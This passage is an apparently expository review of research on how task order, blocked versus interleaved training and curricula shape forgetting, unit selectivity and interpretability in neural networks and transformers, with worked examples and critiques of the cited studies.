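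Jarvis and colleagues attribute this arrangement to differences in learning speed. A pathway learns faster when its inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated across the whole training set, and being active in more contexts can strengthen this correlation. With small initial weights, even a moderate difference in speed has a large effect. If two pathways start at 0.001 and grow exponentially, one twice as fast as the other, the slower one is only at about 0.03 when the faster one reaches 1. By then the faster pathway has removed most of the error, so the slower one has little left to learn.

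A pathway active in every context would learn fastest, but it can't give answers that depend on the combination of object and context. Pathways active in two contexts can give such answers, and in simulations they learned faster than pathways active in one. With four and five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was active in all but one context.

If the pattern extended to two contexts, each pathway would be active in only one. That would fit the rich blob networks, where many units responded under only one cue, although the researchers did not test this case. If it holds, the number of tasks could affect selectivity even under the same schedule. Blocked training might also change which pathways learn fastest, because during a block, a pathway's usefulness in other contexts does not speed up its learning. This is also untested.

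The exact theory assumes that the network's weights quickly line up with the main patterns of correlation in the data. This assumption held well with one hidden layer but failed with two, where the weights lined up at different times across 100 runs, so the theory no longer predicted each run exactly. The typical run still matched the theory, and the context-dependent pathways were still active in two of the three contexts. The method is also useful only when a few pathways can describe the network, which may not be true of large networks trained on less regular data.

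Initial weights can also determine whether units specialise at all. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that specialisation is more likely when the initial weights are unbalanced between layers or have high entropy (a measure of how varied they are). Without specialisation, forgetting changed in one direction as task similarity increased, instead of peaking at intermediate similarity. The earlier explanation of forgetting as a trade-off between reusing and recruiting units therefore depends on units specialising.

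### The best order for many tasks

With more than two tasks, the order itself can affect how well a network performs them all at the end. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived the expected final error of a linear network that learns each task once, until its error stops falling. They found two rules that hold under a wide range of conditions:

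- **Start with the least representative tasks.** Tasks that differ most from the rest should come first, and the most typical should come last.
- **Keep similar tasks apart.** Adjacent tasks should be as dissimilar as possible.

In one example, five tasks form a chain from A to E, where each task is most similar to its neighbours. The order A-B-C-D-E was among the worst, while A-E-C-D-B was among the best. If neighbours have a similarity of 0.5, and similarity halves with each further step along the chain, the dissimilarities (1 minus similarity) between successive tasks add up to 2.0 in the first order and 2.94 in the second. Across all orders and levels of similarity, the worst error was up to about seven times the best. But the better order does not end with C, the most typical task, so the rules are only rough guides.

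In this theory, "dissimilar" mainly means that the tasks use different inputs, not that they require opposite answers to the same input. Dissimilar neighbours can therefore help, even though conflicting tasks cause forgetting.

Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025). Suppose a network has two weights, and each task can be solved by any point on a line. The point where the lines cross solves both tasks. Learning a task moves the weights to the nearest point on its line, so switching between lines that meet at an angle θ multiplies the distance to the crossing point by cos θ. Each switch leaves about 98 per cent of the distance if the lines meet at 10 degrees, but about 17 per cent if they meet at 80 degrees.

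This argument holds only if a single set of weights can solve every task. Even then, training on dissimilar tasks consecutively does not always help. Tsipory and colleagues tested a greedy rule that picks the remaining task that would change the weights most. It usually beat random order, both on synthetic regression tasks and when training only the output layer of an image classifier. But they also constructed sets of tasks for which a single pass in greedy order left a large average error, however many tasks there were. Random orders avoid this problem, as does allowing the greedy rule to repeat tasks.

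Li and Hiratani tested their rules on image classification with multilayer networks. They estimated task similarity by training a network on each task and measuring how well it performed the others without further training. Each rule gave higher average accuracy than both random order and the opposite rule. These results suggest that the rules extend beyond linear networks, at least for image classification tasks of similar difficulty.

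The rules for ordering tasks optimise performance rather than selectivity. The network in Li and Hiratani's theory connects inputs directly to outputs, so it has no hidden units that could become selective or mixed. The image classifiers had hidden units, but the researchers measured only accuracy. The order that best preserves a set of tasks could therefore leave units either more specialised or more shared.

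## Do transformers and language models show the same effects?

Transformers show several of the effects found in smaller networks. They forget after blocked training, and some master a set of tasks only when the tasks arrive one at a time. But transformers can learn from examples in their input without changing any weights, and this learning sometimes works better when the examples come in blocks. Most of the evidence is accuracy scores or information decoded from population activity, so it doesn't show whether training order makes individual units task-selective.

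### Training order and prompt order

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, and usually learns to predict the next one. A language model is a transformer trained to do this on large amounts of text. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and hidden units then transform the result, much as the hidden layer of the blob network does.

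Attention lets a transformer pick up a new task from its input sequence, or prompt. If a prompt pairs "strawberry" with "red" and "banana" with "yellow", a language model can often pair "plum" with "purple". This is in-context learning, which changes the network's activity but not its weights. In-weight learning is the ordinary kind, in which gradient descent changes the weights.

Order can therefore matter both in training and in the prompt. Training order determines when each example changes the weights, so later examples can overwrite what the network learned from earlier ones. Prompt order affects only the network's activations. A later example in the prompt can interfere with how the network uses an earlier one, but it can't erase it, because the attention heads can still read the earlier tokens. Once the prompt ends, its order has no effect unless the network also trains on that prompt.

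The effects of training order and prompt order are hard to separate completely, because each training sequence has an internal order. If every training sequence puts easy examples before hard ones, gradient descent can produce weights that rely on that order. A network may then do better with one prompt order simply because its training sequences had the same order.

### Blocks that help in the prompt and hurt in training

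People learn some tasks better from blocked examples and others better from interleaved ones. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), Russin, Pavlick and Frank argue that a single transformer can show both effects, because in-context learning can favour blocking while in-weight learning favours interleaving.

Their first task used 64 items, divided into two categories. Each item had two features with eight possible values each. One feature determined the category in the rule-like version, and both did in the rotated version. The network studied 16 items from each category and then classified the other 32. In the blocked schedule, all the study items from one category came before those from the other, so the blocks separated the two answers to a single task rather than two different tasks. Every item in a block has the same correct answer, so a network can do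 well within that block by ignoring the items.

A transformer that started from random weights and learned only by gradient descent did better with interleaved examples in both versions. In the blocked schedule, its accuracy on the first category fell sharply while it trained on the second, as it did in the networks trained on blobs in a blocked schedule.

The researchers then trained transformers on many related tasks so that the networks learned to infer a new task from examples in the prompt, which is called metalearning. With their weights frozen, the networks did well on new rule-like tasks and poorly on new rotated ones. They did better on the rule-like tasks when the examples in the prompt came in blocks.

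Finally, the researchers let the same networks learn in both ways at once. When rule-like tasks came in blocks, the networks were almost perfect from the start, so their weights changed little. When those tasks were interleaved, the networks did worse at first but soon caught up by changing their weights. On rotated tasks they made many errors, which led to larger weight changes, and blocked training then caused forgetting.

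Success in context limits learning in the weights because the loss produces smaller updates when the network already predicts well. Transformers usually train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct token. Gradient descent pushes up that token's logit (its score before the softmax) in proportion to 1 − p. If the prompt has already raised p to 0.99, the push is one-fiftieth of what it would be at p = 0.5.

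In the blob model with Hebbian gating, blocked training helped because it caused gates to form in the network's weights, but in these transformers it can help while leaving the weights almost unchanged. A schedule that improves performance may therefore have little effect on the network's lasting representation.

The blocking advantage in the metalearning experiments is partly built in, because the networks had metalearned on rule-like tasks with blocked examples. Russin and colleagues confirmed that the metalearning data determine whether the advantage appears. The experiments show that a transformer can acquire a blocking advantage, but they don't show that attention makes blocked examples easier to learn from in general.

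### Combining colours and animals

The second task tested whether networks could combine what they had learned. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, a preprint of the same study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) gave networks the locations of coloured animals on a grid. Colour determined one coordinate and the type of animal determined the other. The networks saw nine of the 25 combinations of five colours and five animals: every animal in one colour, and one animal in every colour. They then had to locate the other 16.

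The blocked schedule presented one group of examples in full before the other, while the interleaved schedule shuffled all nine examples together. Networks trained from scratch learned the nine examples when they were interleaved but failed on the 16 new combinations under every schedule. After metalearning, networks could locate new combinations from the prompt alone, and did so more accurately when the examples came in blocks.

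In another version, the grid was rotated by 45 degrees, so changing either the colour or the animal altered both coordinates. In-context learning then failed, and further training with weight updates produced an interleaving advantage. The rotated grid still has a regular structure, since each location is a shift for the colour plus a shift for the animal. But its features no longer match the coordinates one-to-one, so "rule-like" here means easy to describe along the given axes.

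The researchers also tested two language models without further training. *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), a short version of the study by Russin, Pavlick and Frank, identifies them as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Both located new combinations well on the ordinary grid, did better with blocked examples, and performed poorly on the rotated grid.

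The models' preference for blocks is more surprising because nobody had trained them on blocked versions of the task. Russin and colleagues speculate that it comes from human writing, which tends to keep related examples together, but they did not test this. Both models are old, so newer ones may handle the rotated grid or interleaved examples better. The researchers did not fine-tune the models (train them further), so the comparison shows only an effect of prompt order.

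### Component tasks in the same sequence

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, looked inside transformers that had learned from structured sequences. The full task was to compute

y = b^(a^x) mod P

where "mod P" means the remainder after dividing by P, which was 59 in the main experiments. The network saw pairs of x and y but not a or b, which it had to infer from the examples. The two component tasks were a^x mod P and b^x mod P.

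The network can't solve the full task by feeding the answer to one component task into the other. With P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, the first component task gives 3² mod 7 = 2, and using 2 as the exponent in the second gives 5² mod 7 = 4. The correct answer to the full task is 5^(3²) mod 7 = 5⁹ mod 7 = 6. The exponent must be reduced modulo P − 1 rather than P, which gives 9 mod 6 = 3 and then 5³ mod 7 = 6. A network that uses the components must therefore compute a^x mod (P − 1), which neither component task provides.

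Each training sequence contained 24 examples. In the curriculum sequences, examples of the two component tasks came before those of the full task. A "10-10-4" curriculum had ten examples of each component task and four of the full task, while a "4-4-16" curriculum had four of each component task and 16 of the full task. Other networks trained without a curriculum, on sequences that each contained only one kind of task. The researchers matched the examples and their weight in the loss, so the main difference was whether the components and the full task appeared in the same sequence.

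On new combinations of a and b, curriculum-trained networks often solved the first example of the full task in a sequence, before seeing any answers to it. They also made fewer errors on later examples than networks trained without a curriculum.

The researchers trained linear decoders, which this literature calls linear probes, to recover a^x mod (P − 1) and b from hidden activity. The results depended on the lengths of the blocks:

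| Training sequences | Decoding of intermediate values during the full task | Full task with mismatched components |
|---|---|---|
| 10-10-4 or 8-8-8 | High throughout, and higher for 10-10-4 | No improvement from further examples |
| 6-6-12 or 4-4-16 | High at the first example, then low | Slight improvement from further examples (4-4-16) |
| No curriculum | Low | Not applicable |

In the mismatch test, the component examples used one pair of values for a and b and the full task used another. Networks that relied on the components had the wrong values and failed. The 4-4-16 network improved a little as it saw more full-task examples, which suggests that it could also infer the answer directly from them. The failures support the decoding results because they are evidence that the networks used the component information.

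The networks also learned these strategies in different orders. The 4-4-16 network learned to solve the full task from many examples before it learned the component tasks. The 10-10-4 network learned the component tasks first, and then its accuracy on the full task rose rapidly. A long final block seems to make the direct strategy useful early in training, which reduces the benefit of computing the intermediate values.

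The curriculum affected the networks' internal representations, but this is not purely an effect of order. Every curriculum sequence had the same arrangement throughout training, and the resulting networks had different weights. Networks trained without a curriculum also never saw the components and the full task in one sequence. Shuffling the three kinds of example within each sequence would separate the effect of their order from the effect of their appearing together. The main results also come from only two random datasets per condition.

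### Linear functions, then quadratic ones

Harmon Bhasin and colleagues (2024) studied training order directly by training transformers on several classes of mathematical function. Their main result, as summarised in *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026), was that transformers tended to do best with a mixed curriculum, which added harder functions while still sampling easier ones, and that they learned some tasks with it that they did not learn with other schedules.

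Rød and colleagues used the same schedules to study how networks handle task changes within a prompt. Their transformers learned linear functions and quadratic functions of two numbers. Each training sequence contained examples of a single function, and the network had to infer that function from the prompt.

| Schedule | First half of training | Second half of training | Share of quadratic training |
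|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Linear | Quadratic | 50% |
| Mixed | Linear | Both, at random | 25% |
| Random | Both, at random | Both, at random | 50% |

In the terms used earlier, the sequential schedule is unprotected blocked training and the random schedule is interleaved training. The mixed schedule is a curriculum that keeps the first task in training, so the network gets only half as much practice on quadratic functions.

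During testing, each prompt began with up to 20 linear examples, switched to up to 20 quadratic ones, and ended with a quadratic question. More linear examples increased the error, and more quadratic examples reduced it, with diminishing returns. The sequential network recovered fastest after the switch, the random network recovered least, and the mixed network fell in between.

In the reverse test, when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear examples, the sequential network did much worse. The random and mixed networks performed similarly in both directions. The sequential network's asymmetry suggests an explanation other than blocked training making networks more flexible. Rød and colleagues interpret it as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

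Forgetting could itself produce the apparent resistance to linear examples. A network that has mostly lost linear functions has only quadratic ones left to apply, so it depends less on identifying which kind the prompt contains. It returns to quadratic functions well because it never fully stopped applying them. The blocked blob networks were misleading in a similar way, since their units seemed to serve both tasks when the network had lost one. Rød and colleagues measured only prediction error, so their results don't show whether the sequential network represents the two classes separately.

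### Adding rules one at a time

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, found a clearer advantage for a curriculum. Their transformers predicted sequences in which each number depends on the two before it:

q_t = a₁q_{t−1} + a₂q_{t−2} mod 127

The pair (a₁, a₂) is the rule. If a sequence begins with 1 and 2, the next number is 3 under the rule (1, 1) and 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 under (2, 3). In one setting, a tag before each number was a task cue that identified the rule. In the other, each sequence followed a single rule that the network had to infer from the numbers.

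With tags, a two-layer transformer learned ten rules in joint training. Without tags, the same network learned only two. Larger networks learned three, but networks with up to 12 layers failed to learn four. (The paper also gives the limit for joint training as four rules in one place, which conflicts with these results.)

The researchers then introduced the untagged rules gradually, starting with two and adding another each time test accuracy reached 95 per cent. Two-layer networks now learned five rules, and four-layer networks learned ten. The earlier rules stayed in training, so this method resembles the cumulative curriculum in the parity experiments more than blocked training, and it avoids most of the usual forgetting.

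Chen and colleagues also made the task harder by hiding some of the numbers. If the rule is (1, 1) and the sequence contains 3, 5 and then a hidden number, the network can still predict the number after that as 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. With two untagged rules and some numbers hidden, joint training failed to learn both rules within 1,200 passes through the data. Two curricula each reached over 98 per cent accuracy in the same four-layer design:

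- **Rule by rule.** The network learned the first rule with hidden numbers, and the researchers then added the second. Accuracy on the first rule dropped at first but recovered with further training.
- **Hidden numbers last.** The network learned both rules with every number visible, and the researchers then began hiding some. Accuracy dropped and recovered to 98 per cent within 40 passes.

A six-layer network learned the same kind of task without a curriculum, so joint training can also find a solution. The curriculum helped a smaller network find one within a limited amount of training.

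The proportion of examples from each rule also mattered. In one experiment, a network learned the second rule from 30 per cent of its possible examples, but failed when the researchers added 5 per cent of the first rule's examples. In another, the network could not learn the first rule from 30 per cent of its examples until the researchers added half of the second rule's examples. Adding a small amount of data from another task can therefore interfere with learning, while adding a large amount can help. A curriculum may work partly because it controls how many examples of each rule the network gets before it has to handle both.

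The paper's main analyses of how the networks represent rules compare different depths, not different training schedules. In two-layer networks trained on two untagged rules, a linear decoder could identify the rule from activity in the second layer but performed near chance in the first. Decoders also performed near chance in one-layer networks, even though these networks eventually learned the task.

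The researchers also gave networks sequences that began with random numbers and ended with a few numbers that followed one of the rules. The networks continued that rule with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so they were using the recent numbers and not the start of the sequence. Neither analysis shows whether the curriculum leads to a different solution. Joint training succeeds with six-layer networks, so researchers could test this by training a second group of that size with a curriculum and comparing the two groups at equal accuracy.

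### Many tasks, one map

Joint training can also make a task learnable. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. The inputs identified each city by number and did not include its coordinates. The seven tasks included calculating the distance between two cities, calculating the angle formed by three, and determining whether two line segments between cities crossed. A network trained only on the crossing task failed to learn it, but a network trained on that task together with any other succeeded.

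Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in different ways. Their activity formed threads for distance, a two-dimensional surface for angles, and separate clusters for compass directions. Park compared these arrangements using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its common linear form, the measure is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two networks' activity for the same cities, with each unit's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 if one pattern is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one network is correlated with any unit in the other.

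Training on more tasks made the networks' representations more alike, even between networks that had no tasks in common. In the later layers Park examined, average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 for networks trained on two or three tasks. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of activity already resembled a world map. One explanation is that fewer representations work for several tasks than for a single task, so different networks end up with similar ones.

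This comparison varies the number of tasks, not their order. Because rotation leaves CKA unchanged, the comparison also can't show whether units became more selective. However, Park found that a network's arrangement of the cities formed within roughly the first 15 per cent of training and then hardly changed, although accuracy kept improving. If this holds under other schedules, the first tasks could have a lasting influence on the representation.

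Park then tested the effect of adding new information after joint training. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them, while continuing to train on the original data. The network had already been trained on all the tasks these questions used.

Fine-tuning on angle questions helped the network answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but fine-tuning on distance questions did not. Adding distance questions could even undo the benefit of another task. Park expected fine-tuning on a pair of tasks to work at least as well as fine-tuning on the better of the two alone, but pairs that included distance generally did worse.

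Park trained a linear decoder to read coordinates from the network's activity for the original cities, then used it to locate the new ones. The errors were nearly ten times as large when fine-tuning included distance questions. A network trained on the new cities from the beginning represented their locations as accurately as those of any other cities, so their position in the ocean did not cause the errors.

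The timing of the new cities therefore seems to matter, but the comparison does not isolate timing from other differences. The network trained on these cities from the beginning learned about them through all seven tasks, while the fine-tuned networks learned about them mainly through one or two. Distance was also the only task that caused this problem, and Park describes the link between its unusual geometry and its poor generalisation as correlational. The result shows that a network can have a shared map for jointly trained tasks and still fail to use it when learning something new.

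### Traces of training order in a language model

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tested whether a language model's activity reveals when it learned something. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on facts about famous people in six successive stages. Each stage covered different people but used the same kinds of questions and answers. They replaced each name with a random alias so the model couldn't rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

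Afterwards, the researchers recorded the model's activity as it read a new question about each alias and averaged the activity for each training stage. When projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A linear decoder distinguished people from the first and last stages with over 90 per cent accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. Stages close together in time were harder to tell apart.

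Several controls link this result to the schedule. Decoders performed at chance when the six datasets were mixed from the start, and when the activity came from the model before fine-tuning. A model usually performs better on recent training material, so a decoder could be detecting forgetting rather than timing. The researchers therefore balanced the data for the size of the activity, the loss and the model's confidence, and found that these did not fully explain the effect.

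The direction mostly reflects how recently the model trained on something. When the researchers trained it on one dataset again in a seventh stage, that dataset's average moved to the "most recent" end of the line. The amount of training also mattered, since 15 passes through a dataset moved its average further than the usual five.

Extensive mixing weakened the effect of training order but did not erase it. After the six stages, the researchers trained the model on all the data together for another 30 passes, six times as many as each dataset had received originally. Accuracy in distinguishing the first stage from the last fell to about 63 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected by chance. If the two groups form bell curves of equal width along the decoder's direction, their averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart at 90 per cent accuracy and about 0.7 at 63 per cent, so mixing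 would have removed roughly three-quarters of the separation.

The trace remained even though the mixed training did not reward it. The researchers suggest that nothing drives gradient descent to remove a difference that doesn't interfere with the task. A final mixed phase can therefore equalise performance without making networks internally identical. The balanced final block in the curriculum experiment with cartoon bugs, for example, may have left differences that accuracy would not reveal.

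The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and in a larger Llama model, with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. With further training, the original model could report which stage an unfamiliar alias came from with about 80 per cent accuracy. The information is therefore available to the model as well as to an outside decoder, though the model needed training to report it.

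### From decoding to unit selectivity

None of the results above is a count of task-selective units. They answer different questions about the network:

| Study | What differed | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russin and colleagues | Blocked or interleaved examples | Accuracy |
| Rød and colleagues | Sequential, mixed or random training | Prediction error |
| Chen and colleagues | Joint training or a curriculum | Accuracy, with decoding only for other comparisons |
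| Lee and colleagues | Components and full task together or apart | Accuracy and linear decoding |
| Park | Number of tasks, and tasks used to add cities | Population geometry, decoding and accuracy |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Stage at which the model learned each fact | Linear decoding |

A decoder combines many units, so it can succeed whether the information is in a few specialised units or spread across all of them. Suppose 100 units each differ slightly between the first and last training stages, by 0.26 standard deviations. If their noise is independent, their sum differs by 0.26 × √100 = 2.6 standard deviations, enough for about 90 per cent accuracy. A decoder that used only one unit would be about 55 per cent accurate.

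FTV could fill this gap, but analysts would have to choose where in the transformer to measure it. The best place is the hidden units between attention layers, because the activation function acts on each one separately. The individual dimensions of the activity passed from layer to layer are less natural units to measure, because rotating that activity and adjusting the surrounding weights to match can leave much of the computation intact.

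Chen and colleagues' tagged sequences would suit such a test because the same two numbers can appear under either rule. An analyst could present all 16,129 pairs of numbers from 0 to 126 under both tags and calculate each hidden unit's FTV for the two rules. Comparing curriculum-trained and jointly trained networks with the same accuracy would show whether the schedule changed how strongly their units specialize in one rule or the other.

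## Can a curriculum be designed to make a network easier to interpret?

A curriculum might make a network easier to interpret, but the available experiments do not isolate that effect. In the closest ones, researchers changed the architecture, the training algorithm or the set of tasks as well as the order. Methods that directly restrict a network's connections have stronger evidence, although they can require far more computation during training.

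### What would count as easier

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand. It defines a circuit as the smallest part of a network that can perform a given task. A curriculum could make the translation easier in several ways, and each needs its own measurement.

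A curriculum could be designed to produce separable lesions, where silencing a group of units damages one task and spares the others. An analyst could then study each group without understanding the whole network.

Smaller circuits can also make a network easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured circuit size on 20 simple Python code-completion tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at a fixed target, then counted the remaining connections. To remove a unit, they fixed its activity at its average value. They summarised the 20 counts with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of unusually large circuits. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary mean of 505.

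A third is intermediate steps that can be decoded, as in the transformers trained on long blocks of component tasks before the full task, although decoding alone is weaker evidence than a lesion.

The most demanding criterion is whether someone who has studied the network can predict how it will handle new inputs. Gao and colleagues did this for a network that closes Python lists with one bracket or two. They found that it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens the average is only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. The same kind of input also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

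These criteria can conflict. Suppose two tasks each need ten units, and six of the ten do the same job in both. A network that shares those six needs 14 units, but silencing the shared ones damages both tasks. A network with separate copies needs 20 units, but silencing any one of them damages only one task. Sharing therefore scores better on unit count and worse on lesion tests.

### Why task-selective units are not enough

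Task-selective units can make a network much easier to describe. In the 20-task network, a circuit diagram for the context tasks needed only three groups of units. A network of 256 recurrent units has 65,536 recurrent weights, but nine averages summarize the connections within and between three groups. This summary works because the units in each group have similar roles, and without such groups the averages would obscure what individual units do.

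However, a unit's selectivity does not show how much the network relies on it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues silenced units in image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. This index poorly predicted how much the network's performance dropped without the unit.

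Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that silencing one unit could badly damage accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helped predict this damage. Such losses barely change overall accuracy. With 1,000 equally common classes, a drop of 30 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points.

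In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos changed networks' class selectivity directly by adding a term to the loss. Networks could lose much of their selectivity with little or no harm to accuracy, and some became more accurate. Increasing selectivity made them less accurate, so a curriculum that maximised selectivity could also reduce accuracy.

These experiments used image classes, and the results may differ for tasks that a cue switches on and off. In the rich blob networks, for example, silencing the units for one task impaired only that task. Anyone claiming that a curriculum produces useful specialisation should therefore test how lesions affect each task separately.

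### Adding a module at each step

Hamidi and colleagues used a curriculum and grew their parity networks module by module. The resulting structure is easy to describe, with one module for each N from 2 upwards, where N is the number of digits to remember.

The order of tasks cannot explain why these networks outperformed ordinary ones, because both kinds followed the same order. They differed in architecture, growth and the freezing of earlier modules. Measuring the effect of order would also require modular networks trained on every N from the start, or on the same values of N in a different order.

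Hamidi and colleagues tested the connections within modules separately from those between modules. They trained the recurrent connections inside the first module, then copied them unchanged into every later module and trained only the connections between modules. With five units per module, these networks reached an N of about 15, while ordinary networks stopped at about 10. When they instead fixed the connections between modules, the networks failed as soon as N reached 3. Most of the task-specific learning therefore seems to occur in the connections from each module to the next.

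This could simplify interpretation, since an analyst could study one recurrent circuit and then compare how its inputs differ between modules. But Hamidi and colleagues measured performance and robustness, not ease of interpretation. Lesions also can't separate the modules, because each one receives input from the previous one, so damaging an early module affects all the later ones. Only the last module could be silenced without affecting another task.

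The modular networks also contain more units. Reaching N = 30 takes 29 modules of 15 units each, or 435 units in total, while the ordinary network with a similar number of trainable parameters has 91. An analyst would have more units to examine but would know in advance which value of N each one serves.

### Alternating between goals with shared parts

Modules can also emerge without anyone building them in. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks by repeatedly selecting the best performers and mutating them. In one experiment, the goal switched every few generations between

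G1 = (X xor Y) and (Z xor W)
G2 = (X xor Y) or (Z xor W)

where "xor" is true when its two inputs differ. Populations that evolved towards one fixed goal usually produced tangled circuits. Alternating goals produced modular ones, with a part for each "xor" and another that combined their outputs.

Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with a score based on

Q = share of connections inside groups − share expected by chance

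Suppose a network has 11 connections and two equal groups. If ten connections lie inside the groups and one runs between them, Q is 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41. If six lie inside and five run between, Q is only 0.05. Q measures wiring, so it doesn't show what each group computes.

Alternation helped because the two goals share parts. A circuit with a separate module for each "xor" can switch goals by changing only its final step, while a tangled circuit may need many changes at once. Selection after each switch therefore favours circuits that can adapt with few mutations. Alternating between goals with no common parts did not have this effect. Modular circuits also lost their modularity once the goal stopped changing.

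This is some of the best evidence that a schedule can create structure, but it does not isolate order either, because the fixed-goal populations faced one goal while the others faced two. A stricter comparison would select for both goals in every generation, which would require adding a task cue. When exactly one "xor" is true, G1 requires the answer "false" and G2 requires "true", so no circuit can satisfy both without a cue indicating which goal applies.

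Results from evolution may also not carry over to gradient descent, which follows the current loss and does not directly reward a network for being easy to change later. The gated linear networks described earlier did learn to divide tasks between paths when trained by gradient descent on alternating blocks, but the researchers had given them fast gates that made this division useful.

### Fractured representations and the path of learning

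In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that the path a network takes during learning shapes its final representation. They compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the whole picture.

Kumar and colleagues studied two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing, from 15 at a time, which ones would become parents of the next generation. A small network generated each picture, and an algorithm called NEAT mutated these networks by changing their weights and sometimes adding units or connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered network without changing its computation. They then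 used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the skull.

The two networks produced skulls that looked identical, but their hidden units differed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network produced orderly variations, such as a taller mouth or a wink, while changing weights in the trained network distorted the skull.

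Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because separate concepts interfere with each other. A "unified factored" representation would compute each concept once and keep different concepts separate.

Here is a small example. Both of these networks compute 2|x|, a shape that is symmetric around zero:

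unified: y = w|x|, with w = 2
fractured: y = a max(0, x) + b max(0, −x), with a = b = 2

Raising w to 3 steepens both sides and keeps the shape symmetric, while raising a to 3 steepens only the right side. If an analyst treated the two sides as two tasks, the fractured network's units would have FTVs of +1 and −1, and the unified network's unit would have an FTV of zero. The fractured network's units would therefore be perfectly selective, even though the network has split a single idea in two. A curriculum designed only to increase task selectivity could encourage this unnecessary duplication.

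Kumar and colleagues base their argument about order on how the Picbreeder skull evolved. Its ancestors first became symmetric, then resembled a face, and only later a skull, so the skull network inherited features from earlier networks. The network trained by gradient descent was instead trained directly on the finished image. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network that learns the two sides of the image separately would later have to merge them, which may be difficult. They suggest that language models face a similar problem when they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, because a model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has mastered arithmetic. The model might then develop a second, cruder form of arithmetic that it uses only for calculus.

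The comparison is not a clean test of this argument, because Picbreeder differs from gradient descent in more than the order of learning. Its networks grew over time, NEAT chose their activation functions, and people selected the pictures. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much NEAT matters. They cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, in which NEAT evolved networks towards a fixed Picbreeder image without human selection. Those networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that NEAT alone does not produce tidy networks. However, size is only an indirect sign of fracturing.

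Human selection makes the weight tests especially hard to interpret. Picbreeder users chose among mutated pictures, so they probably favoured lineages that mutations could change without ruining. The weight tests measure much the same property, because they change a network's weights and check whether its picture still looks like a skull. Picbreeder's networks may therefore be orderly because users selected for orderly changes, as Kashtan and Alon's alternating goals did, rather than because symmetry emerged first.

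Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the fractured network looks disordered only because its features do not line up with individual units. They examined principal components and changed many weights at once in random directions. The network still looked disordered, so the choice of axes is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The result also held for networks that used only ReLU units, but the detailed comparisons cover just three pictures.

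Architecture may explain part of it. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) studies the same kind of problem and reports that gradient descent can find compositional solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. If so, the direct path does not always lead to a fractured representation, and the trained skull network may have had an unsuitable architecture.

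The evidence from language models is weaker still. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. It may have had separate ways of counting objects and animals, or a single counting mechanism that received a poor signal in the second case. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but a correct answer does not show which mechanism produced it.

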